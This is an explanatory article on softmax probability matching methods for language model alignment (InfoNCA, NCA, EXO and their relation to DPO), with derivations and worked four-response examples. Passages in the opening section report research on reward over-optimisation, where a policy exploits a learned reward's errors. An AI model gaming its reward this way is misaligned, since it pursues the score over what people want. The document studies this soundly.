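# Softmax probability matching over multiple sampled responses for language model alignment

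## What are the two softmaxes, and why compare them?

Softmax probability matching trains a language model on several scored responses to the same prompt. A developer samples K responses, gives each one a reward, and converts the K rewards into a probability distribution. The developer then computes a second distribution over the same responses, based on how much training has raised or lowered the model's probability of each one. Training changes the model until the two distributions agree. Both distributions are computed with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one.

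Developers use such methods in post-training, when they train a model that already produces fluent text to give responses that people prefer. The usual objective at this stage comes from reinforcement learning (RL), and comparing the two softmaxes is a way to pursue that objective without running RL.

### The objective and its penalty

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. In the vocabulary of RL this makes it a policy, written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The reference policy μ is the model before alignment training. A reward model is a separate network that gives each prompt and response a number r(x,y), and developers usually train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better. The objective is then to maximise

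J(π_θ) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ || μ),

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions a and b is

KL(a || b) = Σ_y a(y) log(a(y)/b(y)).

It is zero when a and b are identical and positive otherwise. The positive coefficient β sets how much a given departure from μ must raise the reward to be worthwhile.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalising departure: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses. The first reason is a concern about over-optimisation. A learned reward only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,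 measured this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised language models against those. The "true" reward rose at first and later fell, even as the learned reward kept rising.

More recent work ties the safe distance from μ to the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe limiting divergence from a reference policy as the "consensus recipe" against over-optimisation, and ask how large the limit should be. They find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Over the range they tested, from 600 to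 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm rises from about 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the divergence.

However, the penalty does less than this history might suggest. When Gao and colleagues added it, the true reward levelled off earlier but was no higher at any given distance from the starting model. They liken the effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy close to μ is still maximising the wrong reward if the reward is wrong, and notes that some large RL runs now omit the penalty. The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), on tasks with automatically checkable answers, raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 because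 the penalty pulled the model back towards its weaker starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from a different safeguard, which steers training towards flat regions of the objective, where the reward model tends to be more accurate.

The argument from variety holds even if the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the KL penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or splits it among several if they tie). A language model that can give only one answer to each prompt is hardly a distribution any more, and softmax matching needs a distribution to match.

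### The target policy and the sum nobody can compute

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and write the penalty out in full:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))] = −β E_π[log(π(y|x) / (μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

The quantity μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) is positive for every response that μ can produce, but over all responses it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x), the partition function:

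Z(x) = Σ_y μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, the target policy:

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Putting π* back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π || π*), which reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, which also shows that a policy's J is below the maximum by exactly β times KL(π || π*). This divergence differs from the penalty in J, which measures distance from μ.

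The target policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities to favor responses with higher reward. At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. As β approaches zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward response, which is the degenerate case that Korbak and colleagues describe.

In practice, π* can't be computed exactly from its formula, because the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model builds text from), there are 10^1000 sequences of 200 tokens, and each would need a probability from the reference policy and a score from the reward model. A developer can estimate Z(x) by sampling, since it is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from μ, but at low β a few very rare responses may account for most of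 that average.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards over the reference policy's responses, so Z(x) can be computed if that distribution is known. The method therefore replaces each raw reward with its quantile, the fraction of reference responses that score no higher. For continuous rewards, the quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and Z(x) equals β(exp(1/β) − 1). The target policy then reflects how a response ranks among the reference policy's responses, but not the size of the gaps between the original rewards. For an arbitrary reward, Z(x) is still hard to compute.

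### Forward and reverse divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction will matter throughout. Forward KL is the divergence from target to policy:

KL(π* || π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log(π*(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)).

Reverse KL exchanges the two:

KL(π_θ || π*) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log(π_θ(y|x)/π*(y|x)).

The penalised RL objective minimises reverse KL, as the identity above shows. Forward KL weights each response by its probability under the target, so it is large when the policy gives almost no probability to responses that are likely under the target. Reverse KL weights each response by its probability under the policy, so it is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under the target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the standard labels "mode covering" for forward KL, because it favours spreading probability over all the target's peaks, and "mode seeking"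 for reverse KL, because a policy can concentrate on one peak and miss the rest. The two are also called "inclusive" and "exclusive" KL.

These labels apply to a restricted policy, one that cannot represent π* exactly. A fully flexible policy can drive either divergence to zero, and then it equals π*. The two divergences have different gradients, though, so training may pass through different policies on the way there.

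Reverse and forward KL also differ in what a developer has to sample. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, which are easy to generate. Forward KL is an average over responses from π*, so Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call it intractable in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. In their example of finding a short route through 20 cities, the partition function would sum over roughly 10^18 tours. They note that the sum over a small group of sampled responses is trivial to compute.

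### From preferences to a policy score

The reward softmax needs only rewards. The policy's side needs a number for each response that can stand next to a reward, and that number comes from work on pairwise preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))).

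This is already a softmax over two rewards. It depends only on their difference, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rests on turning the formula for the target policy around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

A reward is therefore a scaled log ratio of two policies plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Because both responses in a comparison share a prompt, the term with Z(x) cancels, and the preference probability depends only on the two log ratios. They then replace π* with the trainable policy π_θ and train it to predict the human preferences, so they don't need a separate reward model. Over-optimisation still occurs, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward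 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL also describes DPO and related methods.

What softmax matching takes from DPO is the scaled log ratio. Write it with its own coefficient, β_π:

s(x,y) = β_π log(π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)).

This is the policy score. It is zero for every response before training starts, positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under μ, and negative for those it has made less likely. In DPO, β_π is β.

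### Two distributions over the same candidates

Now take K responses y₁, …, y_K from the reference policy, the candidate set, with rewards r₁, …, r_K and policy scores s₁, …, s_K. The reward softmax is

q_i = exp(r_i/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r),

where β_r is a temperature: the lower it is, the more of the distribution goes to the best candidates. The policy softmax is

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

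*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair in a method named InfoNCA, with q as the labels and p as the predictions. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pair in a method named EXO, but reverses the divergence between them. It also shows that the β of the target policy is the product β_π β_r.

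The reason for comparing p with q is that they coincide when the policy is the target. Suppose π_θ = π*. Then each candidate's log ratio is r_i/β − log Z(x), and multiplying by β_π gives the score

s_i = r_i/β_r − β_π log Z(x).

The last term is the same for all K candidates. After exponentiation it becomes a common factor in the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels, leaving p_i = q_i. Any other constant that the candidates share also cancels. For example, a reward model that scores every response to one prompt ten points too high produces the same reward softmax as a model without that bias.

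The converse also holds if the two softmaxes agree on every candidate set that μ could produce. Agreement on a set means that s_i − s_j = (r_i − r_j)/β_r for each pair in it. If this is true of all pairs of responses, the log ratio log(π_θ/μ) must equal r/β plus a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt. A language model's probabilities sum to one by construction, so c(x) must be −log Z(x), and therefore π_θ = π* without anyone having to compute the partition function Z(x).

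The policy softmax uses the ratio π_θ/μ rather than π_θ alone because the candidates are sampled from μ. Responses that are more likely under μ already appear more often in the candidate sets, and without the division by μ the softmax would favour them a second time. The ratio is an importance weight, the standard correction for using samples from one distribution to study another. On this reading, p holds the weights for the current policy and, when β_r = β, q holds the weights for the target policy. Each set of weights is divided by its own sum, a step called self-normalisation, instead of by the unknown Z(x). With few responses this is an approximation. Aouad and colleagues rely on it in their experiments, where they use a reward softmax over 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt in place of the target policy.

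Newer methods vary this approach. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), on image generation and robotics, also normalises rewards and policy probabilities within one group so that the shared constant cancels, and contrasts this with FlowRL, which trains an extra component to estimate Z(x). Li and colleagues match two softmaxes over a group of reasoning attempts, but their method is less closely related. It uses the policy's average log-probability per token, with no reference policy in the denominator, and measures disagreement by squared error. Their policy softmax therefore does not start out uniform, and the argument that matching leads to π* does not apply to it.

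### Four responses, worked through

Suppose the reference policy μ produces four responses with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the reward temperature is 1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 11.475. Dividing each by the sum gives the reward softmax. Before training, the policy equals μ, so all four scores are zero and the policy softmax is 0.25 for each response, even if μ makes one response a thousand times more likely than another. The last two columns show what each response contributes to the divergence in each direction.

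| Reward | Reward softmax q | Policy softmax p | Forward: q log(q/p) | Reverse: p log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.25 | 0.6092 | −0.2365 |
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.25 | −0.0128 | 0.0135 |
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.25 | −0.0918 | 0.2635 |
| −1 | 0.032 | 0.25 | −0.0658 | 0.5135 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.4388 | 0.5539 |

On a candidate set, forward KL means KL(q||p), here about 0.44, and reverse KL means KL(p||q), about 0.55. The totals are close, but different responses contribute most to each. Only the best response adds to the forward divergence, because the policy gives it a probability of 0.25, below the 0.644 implied by the rewards. It contributes about 0.61, and the negative contributions of the other three bring the total down to 0.44. The worst response contributes most to the reverse divergence, since the policy gives it about eight times the probability implied by the rewards.

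The temperature changes how large a correction is needed. With the same rewards, the best response's share of the reward softmax is 0.865 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.644 at 1, and 0.455 at 2.

With β_π = 1, both divergences fall to zero if training moves the policy scores to 2, 1, 0 and −1, or to −3, −4, −5 and −6, since only the differences between scores matter. In the first case, the policy produces the best response about 7.4 times as often as μ did. In the second, it produces that response about a twentieth as often as μ did and reduces the other three by even larger factors, so the lost probability has gone to responses outside the candidate set. The four rewards don't determine which outcome is closer to the target policy, because that depends on Z(x), and therefore on the rewards of all the unsampled responses.

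## How does InfoNCA turn rewards into soft labels?

InfoNCA trains a language model as if it were a classifier. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the reward softmax q, which serves as the labels, and the policy softmax p. The labels are soft because each response gets a share of the probability that grows with its reward, whereas a hard label would give all the probability to one response.

Chen and colleagues derive this loss from noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a technique Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010 for fitting probability models whose partition functions are impractical to compute. NCE turns fitting into a classification problem in which the model learns to distinguish real data from noise (*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2025). In InfoNCA, the target policy π* takes the place of the real data, and the reference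 policy μ supplies the noise.

### Which response came from the target policy?

Suppose for now that β_π = 1, so that β_r = β, and that a developer could sample from π*. The developer picks a position ν at random from 1 to K, draws y_ν from π*, and draws the other K − 1 responses independently from μ. The task is to infer ν from the K responses and their rewards.

Leaving the prompt x out of the notation, the probability of the candidate set given ν is

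P(y₁, …, y_K | ν) = π*(y_ν) ∏_{i≠ν} μ(y_i) = [π*(y_ν)/μ(y_ν)] ∏_i μ(y_i).

The last product is the same for every ν. All positions were equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

P(ν = i | y₁, …, y_K) = [π*(y_i)/μ(y_i)] / Σ_j [π*(y_j)/μ(y_j)].

From the formula for the target policy, each ratio π*(y_i)/μ(y_i) equals exp(r_i/β)/Z(x). The partition function cancels, and what remains is exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β), which is q_i. (The main text of the InfoNCA paper prints this posterior without the temperature, but the proof in its appendix includes it.)

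A soft label is therefore the probability that a given response came from the target policy, π*. In the earlier four-response example, this probability is 64% for the best response and 3% for the worst. We can't be certain which response came from π*, because μ sometimes produces good responses and π* sometimes produces bad ones.

Replacing π* with the trainable policy π_θ in the same calculation gives the policy softmax p_i. Training then maximises the average of log p_ν, where p_ν is the probability that the posterior computed with π_θ assigns to the true position ν.

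### Drawing every candidate from the reference policy

A developer who could sample from π* would have no need to train anything. Importance weighting removes this requirement. The expression for P(y₁, …, y_K | ν) above is the probability of drawing all K responses from μ, multiplied by the weight exp(r_ν/β)/Z(x). The developer can therefore draw every candidate from μ and weight each term of the loss. Averaging over the K possible positions gives

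L_exact = −E_μ[(1/K) Σ_i (exp(r_i/β)/Z(x)) log p_i].

The exact partition function is now back, inside the weights. Chen and colleagues replace it with the average over the same K samples,

Ẑ = (1/K) Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The weight on log p_i then becomes exactly q_i, and the loss for one candidate set is

L = −Σ_i q_i log p_i.

Replacing Z(x) with Ẑ changes how much each candidate set counts in the loss. The exact weight (1/K) exp(r_i/β)/Z(x) equals q_i multiplied by Ẑ/Z(x), which is the same for all K responses in the set. The exact loss therefore multiplies each set's practical loss by Ẑ/Z(x), and within any single set both losses are lowest when p = q.

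Suppose a second candidate set for the same prompt has rewards −1, −2, −3 and −4. It has the same reward softmax as the first set, but its Ẑ is smaller by a factor of e³, or about 20. The exact loss therefore gives the second set about a twentieth of the weight of the first, while the practical loss weights them equally. At β = 0.1 the factor would be e³⁰, about ten trillion, so a few sets with exceptionally good responses would dominate the exact loss. The practical loss avoids this, but it gives the differences among four poor responses as much weight as those among four good ones.

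The weights matter only when the policy is too restricted to fit every candidate set, because they then affect which sets it gets wrong. A fully flexible policy can make p equal q on every set at once, so π* is the optimum of both losses. Chen and colleagues explain the role of K by saying that more responses give a better estimate of Z(x), but for InfoNCA an error in that estimate only changes the weight of the whole set.

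The derivation so far fixes β_π at 1. In practice, Chen and colleagues let it vary, as DPO does, which makes the target policy's β equal to β_π β_r.

By default, Chen and colleagues set both coefficients to 0.01, which makes β equal to 0.0001. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds under the target by e^10,000, so the target puts nearly all its probability on the single best response. After one epoch of training, their InfoNCA model had a measured KL divergence of only 0.47 from its starting point. The optimum therefore probably influenced the result less than the training path and stopping point did.

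### The loss and its gradient

Cross-entropy separates into two parts:

−Σ_i q_i log p_i = H(q) + KL(q || p), where H(q) = −Σ_i q_i log q_i.

H(q) is the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the forward KL on the candidate set. The KL term reaches zero when the scores match the scaled rewards up to a constant. The loss itself then equals H(q), although Chen and colleagues remark that it reaches zero.

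In the four-response example, the loss starts at log 4, or 1.386, and cannot go below 0.948. The difference, 0.439, is the forward divergence in the earlier table. With the same rewards, the minimum loss is 0.46 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.25 at a temperature of 2. If all four responses had equal rewards, the loss would stay at 1.386 even though the untrained policy already matched the labels. Comparing loss curves across temperatures or datasets therefore requires subtracting the label entropy first.

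For the gradient, substitute the definition of p into the loss. Because the labels sum to one,

L = −Σ_i q_i s_i + log Σ_j exp(s_j), and so ∂L/∂s_i = p_i − q_i.

Before training, p is 0.25 for every response, and the four gradient components are −0.394, 0.013, 0.163 and 0.218. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction, so the best response's score rises and the other three fall. The second response's score falls slightly even though its reward of 1 is above the average of 0.5, because its label of 0.237 is below 0.25. If the scores could move independently, one step of size 1 would take them to 0.394, −0.013, −0.163 and −0.218 and reduce the loss from 1.386 to 1.187.

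In a real model, the responses' probabilities cannot move independently because they all depend on the same parameters. The gradient with respect to those parameters is β_π Σ_i (p_i − q_i) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x). A step that raises one response's probability may also raise or lower the probabilities of other responses, both inside and outside the candidate set.

### Why K need not be large

The derivation does not require many candidates, and a theorem about NCE shows how small the number can be. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) studies models that have a separate partition function for each input, as language models do for each prompt. In the ranking version of NCE, the model must pick out one real example from a group that also contains noise samples. The name is a little misleading, since the model only has to put the real example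 first.

Ma and Collins proved that this version is consistent with any fixed number of noise samples, even one, meaning that the fitted distribution converges to the true one as the number of training examples grows. In their proof, the objective with unlimited data is an average of cross-entropies between the true posterior and the model's posterior, one for each possible group. As with the two softmaxes earlier, if the two posteriors agree on every group, the full distributions also agree.

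They contrast this with an older method that used importance sampling to approximate the gradient of the likelihood. That approximation is biased, and the bias disappears only as the number of samples goes to infinity. More noise samples still make ranking NCE more efficient. Once the number of noise samples K is large enough, the asymptotic mean squared error of ranking NCE exceeds that of maximum likelihood by at most a constant divided by √K. In their simulations, the choice of K mattered less as the number of training examples grew.

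The theorem applies directly to the loss with exact Z(x), which is ranking NCE rewritten with importance weights. The same reasoning covers the practical loss, because all the candidate sets share an optimum, and changing their positive weights does not move it. Even with K = 2, InfoNCA would recover π* given a fully flexible policy, correct rewards and unlimited candidate sets. Real training is far from these conditions. For example, Chen and colleagues used a dataset with only one set of four responses for each prompt.

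### Two responses and a hard label: DPO

With two responses, the reward softmax reduces to

q₁ = σ((r₁ − r₂)/β_r),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the better response's label is 0.731 at a temperature of 1, 0.881 at 0.5 and 0.99995 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the label approaches 1, whatever the size of the gap, and the loss becomes

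−log p₁ = −log σ(s₁ − s₂),

which is the DPO loss with response 1 as the preferred response.

In this limit, the labels no longer depend on the size of the reward gap, and the loss has no finite minimizer. With a label of 0.731, the gradient is zero when s₁ − s₂ = 1, but with a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as s₁ − s₂ grows.

DPO can also correspond to soft labels. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, each label is the choice of a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model. If many judges compare the same pair, a fraction σ(r₁ − r₂) of them prefer response 1. The loss is linear in the label, so its average over the judges equals the InfoNCA loss with K = 2 and β_r = 1. This averaging gives DPO a finite optimum, because without repeated or otherwise overlapping comparisons, a flexible model can fit every hard label and push the gaps towards infinity.

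Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group, derive DPO without taking a limit in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*. They assume that the preferred response is a sample from π* and that the rejected response is a noise sample, which is used to estimate the partition function. Ranking NCE with one noise sample is then exactly DPO. This is a strong assumption, because the better of two responses from an ordinary model is not in general a sample from the target policy. InfoNCA's posterior represents the uncertainty about which response is the target sample and which is noise.

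InfoNCA's soft labels can be almost hard in practice. Its main experiments use ratings from 0 to 10, and the published pseudocode divides them by the temperature without rescaling. At the default temperature of 0.01, a half-point lead multiplies a response's odds by e⁵⁰, so the best response gets essentially the whole label unless there is a tie. The method still compares that response with three alternatives at once, but it makes little use of how much worse each one is.

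### Why the best response can become less likely

InfoNCA and DPO depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The loss can therefore decrease even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the probabilities of the other responses fall more.

Some loss of probability is unavoidable. *From r to Q* (2024) shows this for DPO by averaging the log ratio over responses from the reference policy. In terms of policy scores,

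E_μ[s(x,y)] = −β_π KL(μ || π_θ).

The right-hand side is negative whenever π_θ differs from μ, so the scores of responses sampled from μ must fall on average. Developers often create the reference policy by training a model on the preferred responses from the same dataset, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Those responses then resemble samples from μ, so their average score should fall too. In the paper's summarisation experiment, the scores of preferred responses fell after this kind of SFT and stayed above zero without it.

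Suppose the four responses in the example are the only ones μ can produce, each with probability 0.25, and β_π = β_r = 1. Then Z(x) is 2.869, and the scores under the target policy π* are 0.946, −0.054, −1.054 and −2.054. Only the best response has a positive score, so only it gains probability relative to μ. The scores average −0.554, the negative of the reverse divergence in the earlier table.

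Suppose instead that those four responses share 90% of μ's probability equally and that a fifth response, with a reward of 5, has the other 10%. Z(x) rises to 17.4, and the target policy produces the reward-2 response only 0.42 times as often as μ does. If a candidate set omits the fifth response, its best member should therefore become less likely. A response should gain probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x).

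A fall can also be much larger than the target requires. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it "likelihood displacement" when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability has to go to responses outside the training data.

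The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train small and medium-sized models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to preferred and rejected responses with similar internal representations. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the drop in refusals.

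Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute the displacement to the cancelled partition function. Without it, the loss has no term that keeps the total probability of the observed responses near its original value. They add a penalty that does this, using length-adjusted probabilities, and find less displacement. They also find that a few tokens account for much of the decline. In one DPO-trained model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, while the largest drop within a response was typically around 10. This helps explain how a model can write better responses while giving lower probability to the preferred ones in its training data.

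The most extreme evidence comes from *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026), which trained models to reproduce a ranking of four responses. One model put the correct response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, yet almost every text it generated degenerated into repetitions of a single token. Similar collapses occurred in 14 of the 17 base models tested. Training had shifted the model's internal states in a direction common to good and bad responses, which lowered all the scores by similar amounts and barely affected the loss. InfoNCA's loss is also insensitive to such shared changes in score, but the result may not fully carry over. The score in these experiments was the average log-probability per token, with no reference policy, and standard DPO did not collapse at its usual settings. Soft labels also stop pushing the scores apart once they reach a finite gap, though that gap is enormous if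 the temperature is very low.

### NCA and the absolute level of the scores

Chen and colleagues attribute the falling likelihoods to the reliance on relative scores, and they propose a companion loss, NCA, that also fixes their level. It uses the binary version of NCE, which considers one response at a time. A response y comes from π* or from μ with equal probability, and the task is to say which. By Bayes' rule,

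P(y came from π*) = π*(y|x)/(μ(y|x) + π*(y|x)) = σ(r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)).

There are no other candidates here, so log Z(x) does not cancel. With β_π = 1, the model's version of this probability is σ(s). A correct classifier must therefore have s = r/β − log Z(x), with no free constant. After the same importance weighting and the same replacement of Z(x) by Ẑ, the loss for a candidate set is

L_NCA = −Σ_i [q_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i)].

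The first term raises every score in proportion to its label, and the second lowers all of them equally. At the start of training, the gradient for each score is (1/K − q_i)/2, half of InfoNCA's. The two losses behave differently once the scores move. For a single candidate set, NCA's gradient is zero only at s_i = log(K q_i), which gives scores of 0.946, −0.054, −1.054 and −2.054 in the four-response example. The best response's label is never below 1/K, so its score at this point is never negative.

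These are the target policy's scores if Ẑ equals Z(x), so NCA, unlike InfoNCA, is sensitive to an error in Ẑ. When the candidate set omits the fifth response, which has a reward of 5, NCA pushes the score of the response with a reward of 2 towards 0.946, although the correct value is −0.858. With β_π = 1, the policy that minimizes the average loss over many candidate sets is equivalent to drawing K responses from μ and selecting one at random with probabilities q. For finite K, this policy is generally less concentrated on high rewards than π*.

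Ma and Collins also find that binary NCE is consistent only if the partition function is the same for every input, or if the model's scores can adjust for the variation. In their counterexample, two inputs have partition functions of 4 and 6, and the binary method estimates the odds between two labels as 3/7 when the true value is 1/3. NCA meets the condition only when β_π = 1, because μ exp(s) is then the policy π_θ itself, which sums to one for every prompt. For β_π below 1, the average of exp(s) under μ is less than one for every policy except μ, but the solution in Chen and colleagues' theorem requires it to equal one. Their experiments used values such as 0.01 and 0.1, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. InfoNCA avoids the problem because its scores have a free constant.

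NCA still raised the likelihood of preferred responses in Chen and colleagues' experiments, as intended, whereas DPO lowered it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference explains NCA's better results on mathematics and coding. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) independently tested NCA on speech models in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, using pairs with hard labels. With such labels, NCA's score for the preferred response settles at log 2, which would make that response 1,024 times as likely as under μ at β_π = 0.1.

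When Vu and colleagues trained one model to prefer real recordings to its own output, the recordings' average log-probability per token fell by 0.348 under DPO and rose by 0.033 under NCA. A speech recogniser got 3.87% of words wrong before training, 4.59% after DPO and 3.76% after NCA. With β_π lowered to 0.01, the error rate was 29.78% after DPO and 3.67% after NCA.

The pattern changed when the preferred speech came from a stronger synthesiser. DPO again made the preferred speech less likely, by 0.318 per token, but its error rate fell to 3.27%. NCA made that speech slightly more likely, but its error rate fell only to 3.62%.

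## How does EXO match the softmaxes in the other direction?

InfoNCA compares the two softmaxes with forward KL. Efficient exact optimisation (EXO), the method of Ji and colleagues, uses the same candidates, rewards and policy scores but reverses the divergence:

L = KL(p || q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i).

Both losses are lowest when p = q, but their gradients differ before that point. Ji and colleagues prefer this direction because the RL objective uses it.

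### From the RL objective to a candidate set

The first case is β_π = 1 and β_r = β. Here, maximising the penalised RL objective means minimising KL(π_θ || π*), as the earlier identity showed. An RL algorithm does this with responses sampled from the current policy. Because the parameters being trained also affect which responses are sampled, a developer can't simply differentiate the average over the samples. RL algorithms instead estimate the gradient indirectly, and Ji and colleagues say they looked for an alternative because these estimates have high variance.

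Their alternative is to average over responses from the reference policy. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

KL(π_θ || π*) = E_μ[w(y) log(w(y)/v(y))],

where w(y) = π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x) and v(y) = π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). The samples now come from a fixed model, and θ appears only in the function being averaged, so ordinary backpropagation works.

With K responses from μ, the direct estimate is (1/K) Σ_i w_i log(w_i/v_i). Both w and v average to one under μ, so Σ_j w_j and Σ_j v_j are each close to K when K is large. Self-normalisation replaces w_i/K with p_i = w_i/Σ_j w_j and v_i/K with q_i = v_i/Σ_j v_j, so the estimate becomes Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i).

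Ji and colleagues say they normalise because Z(x) is intractable. With β_π = 1, however, this doesn't matter, because Z(x) contributes only the term log Z(x) × E_μ[w]. E_μ[w] is always one, so the term is a constant with no gradient. A developer could drop it and average w_i(log w_i − r_i/β) instead.

That simpler estimate is unstable. On a finite candidate set, adding ten points to every reward would change its gradient but leave q the same. The weight w_i is also a product of one ratio per token, so it can be extremely large or small for a long response, while p_i always lies between zero and one. However, self-normalisation introduces an error that disappears only as K goes to infinity. Ji and colleagues prove that, in this limit, EXO's gradient points in the same direction as the RL objective's.

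### Two temperatures and the tempered policy

For other values of β_π, the exponential of the policy score is (π_θ/μ)^β_π, which is no longer the ratio of the trained policy to the reference. Up to a constant, it is the ratio of a different policy to the reference:

π̃_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y|x)^β_π μ(y|x)^(1−β_π) / N_θ(x),

where N_θ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the tempered policy. For β_π between 0 and 1, it lies between μ and π_θ, and at β_π = 0.5 it is their normalised geometric mean.

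Because N_θ(x) is the same for all K candidates, it cancels in the policy softmax. The policy softmax p therefore holds the self-normalised weights of the tempered policy, and q holds those of a target policy computed with β_r in place of β. EXO matches these two policies, which corresponds to maximising

E[r(x,y)] − β_r KL(π̃_θ || μ),

with the expectation over responses from π̃_θ. Self-normalisation is harder to avoid here than at β_π = 1, because N_θ(x) is a sum over all responses and changes as the policy trains.

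To find the optimum of a fully flexible policy, set the tempered policy equal to its target:

π_θ^β_π μ^(1−β_π) ∝ μ exp(r/β_r), and so π_θ ∝ μ exp(r/(β_π β_r)).

This is π* with β = β_π β_r. Suppose that μ can produce only the four responses with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, each with probability 0.25, and that β_r = 1 and β_π = 0.5. The trained policy should then reach probabilities of 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, the target at β = 0.5. The normalised geometric mean of this policy and μ is 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, which is the reward softmax from the earlier table.

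In this notation, the usual RL objective has β_π = 1 and β_r = β, while DPO has β_π = β and β_r = 1. Settings with the same product β_πβ_r have the same optimum but different losses. With β = 0.05 and β_r = 1, the best of the four responses has a label of 0.644, and neighbouring scores should differ by 1. With β_r = 0.05 instead, the label is within a few billionths of 1, and neighbouring scores should differ by 20. Either way, a one-point lead in reward should multiply a response's odds under the trained policy by e²⁰, or about 485 million. For most of their tasks, Ji and colleagues chose β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 0.1, which also gives β = 0.05.

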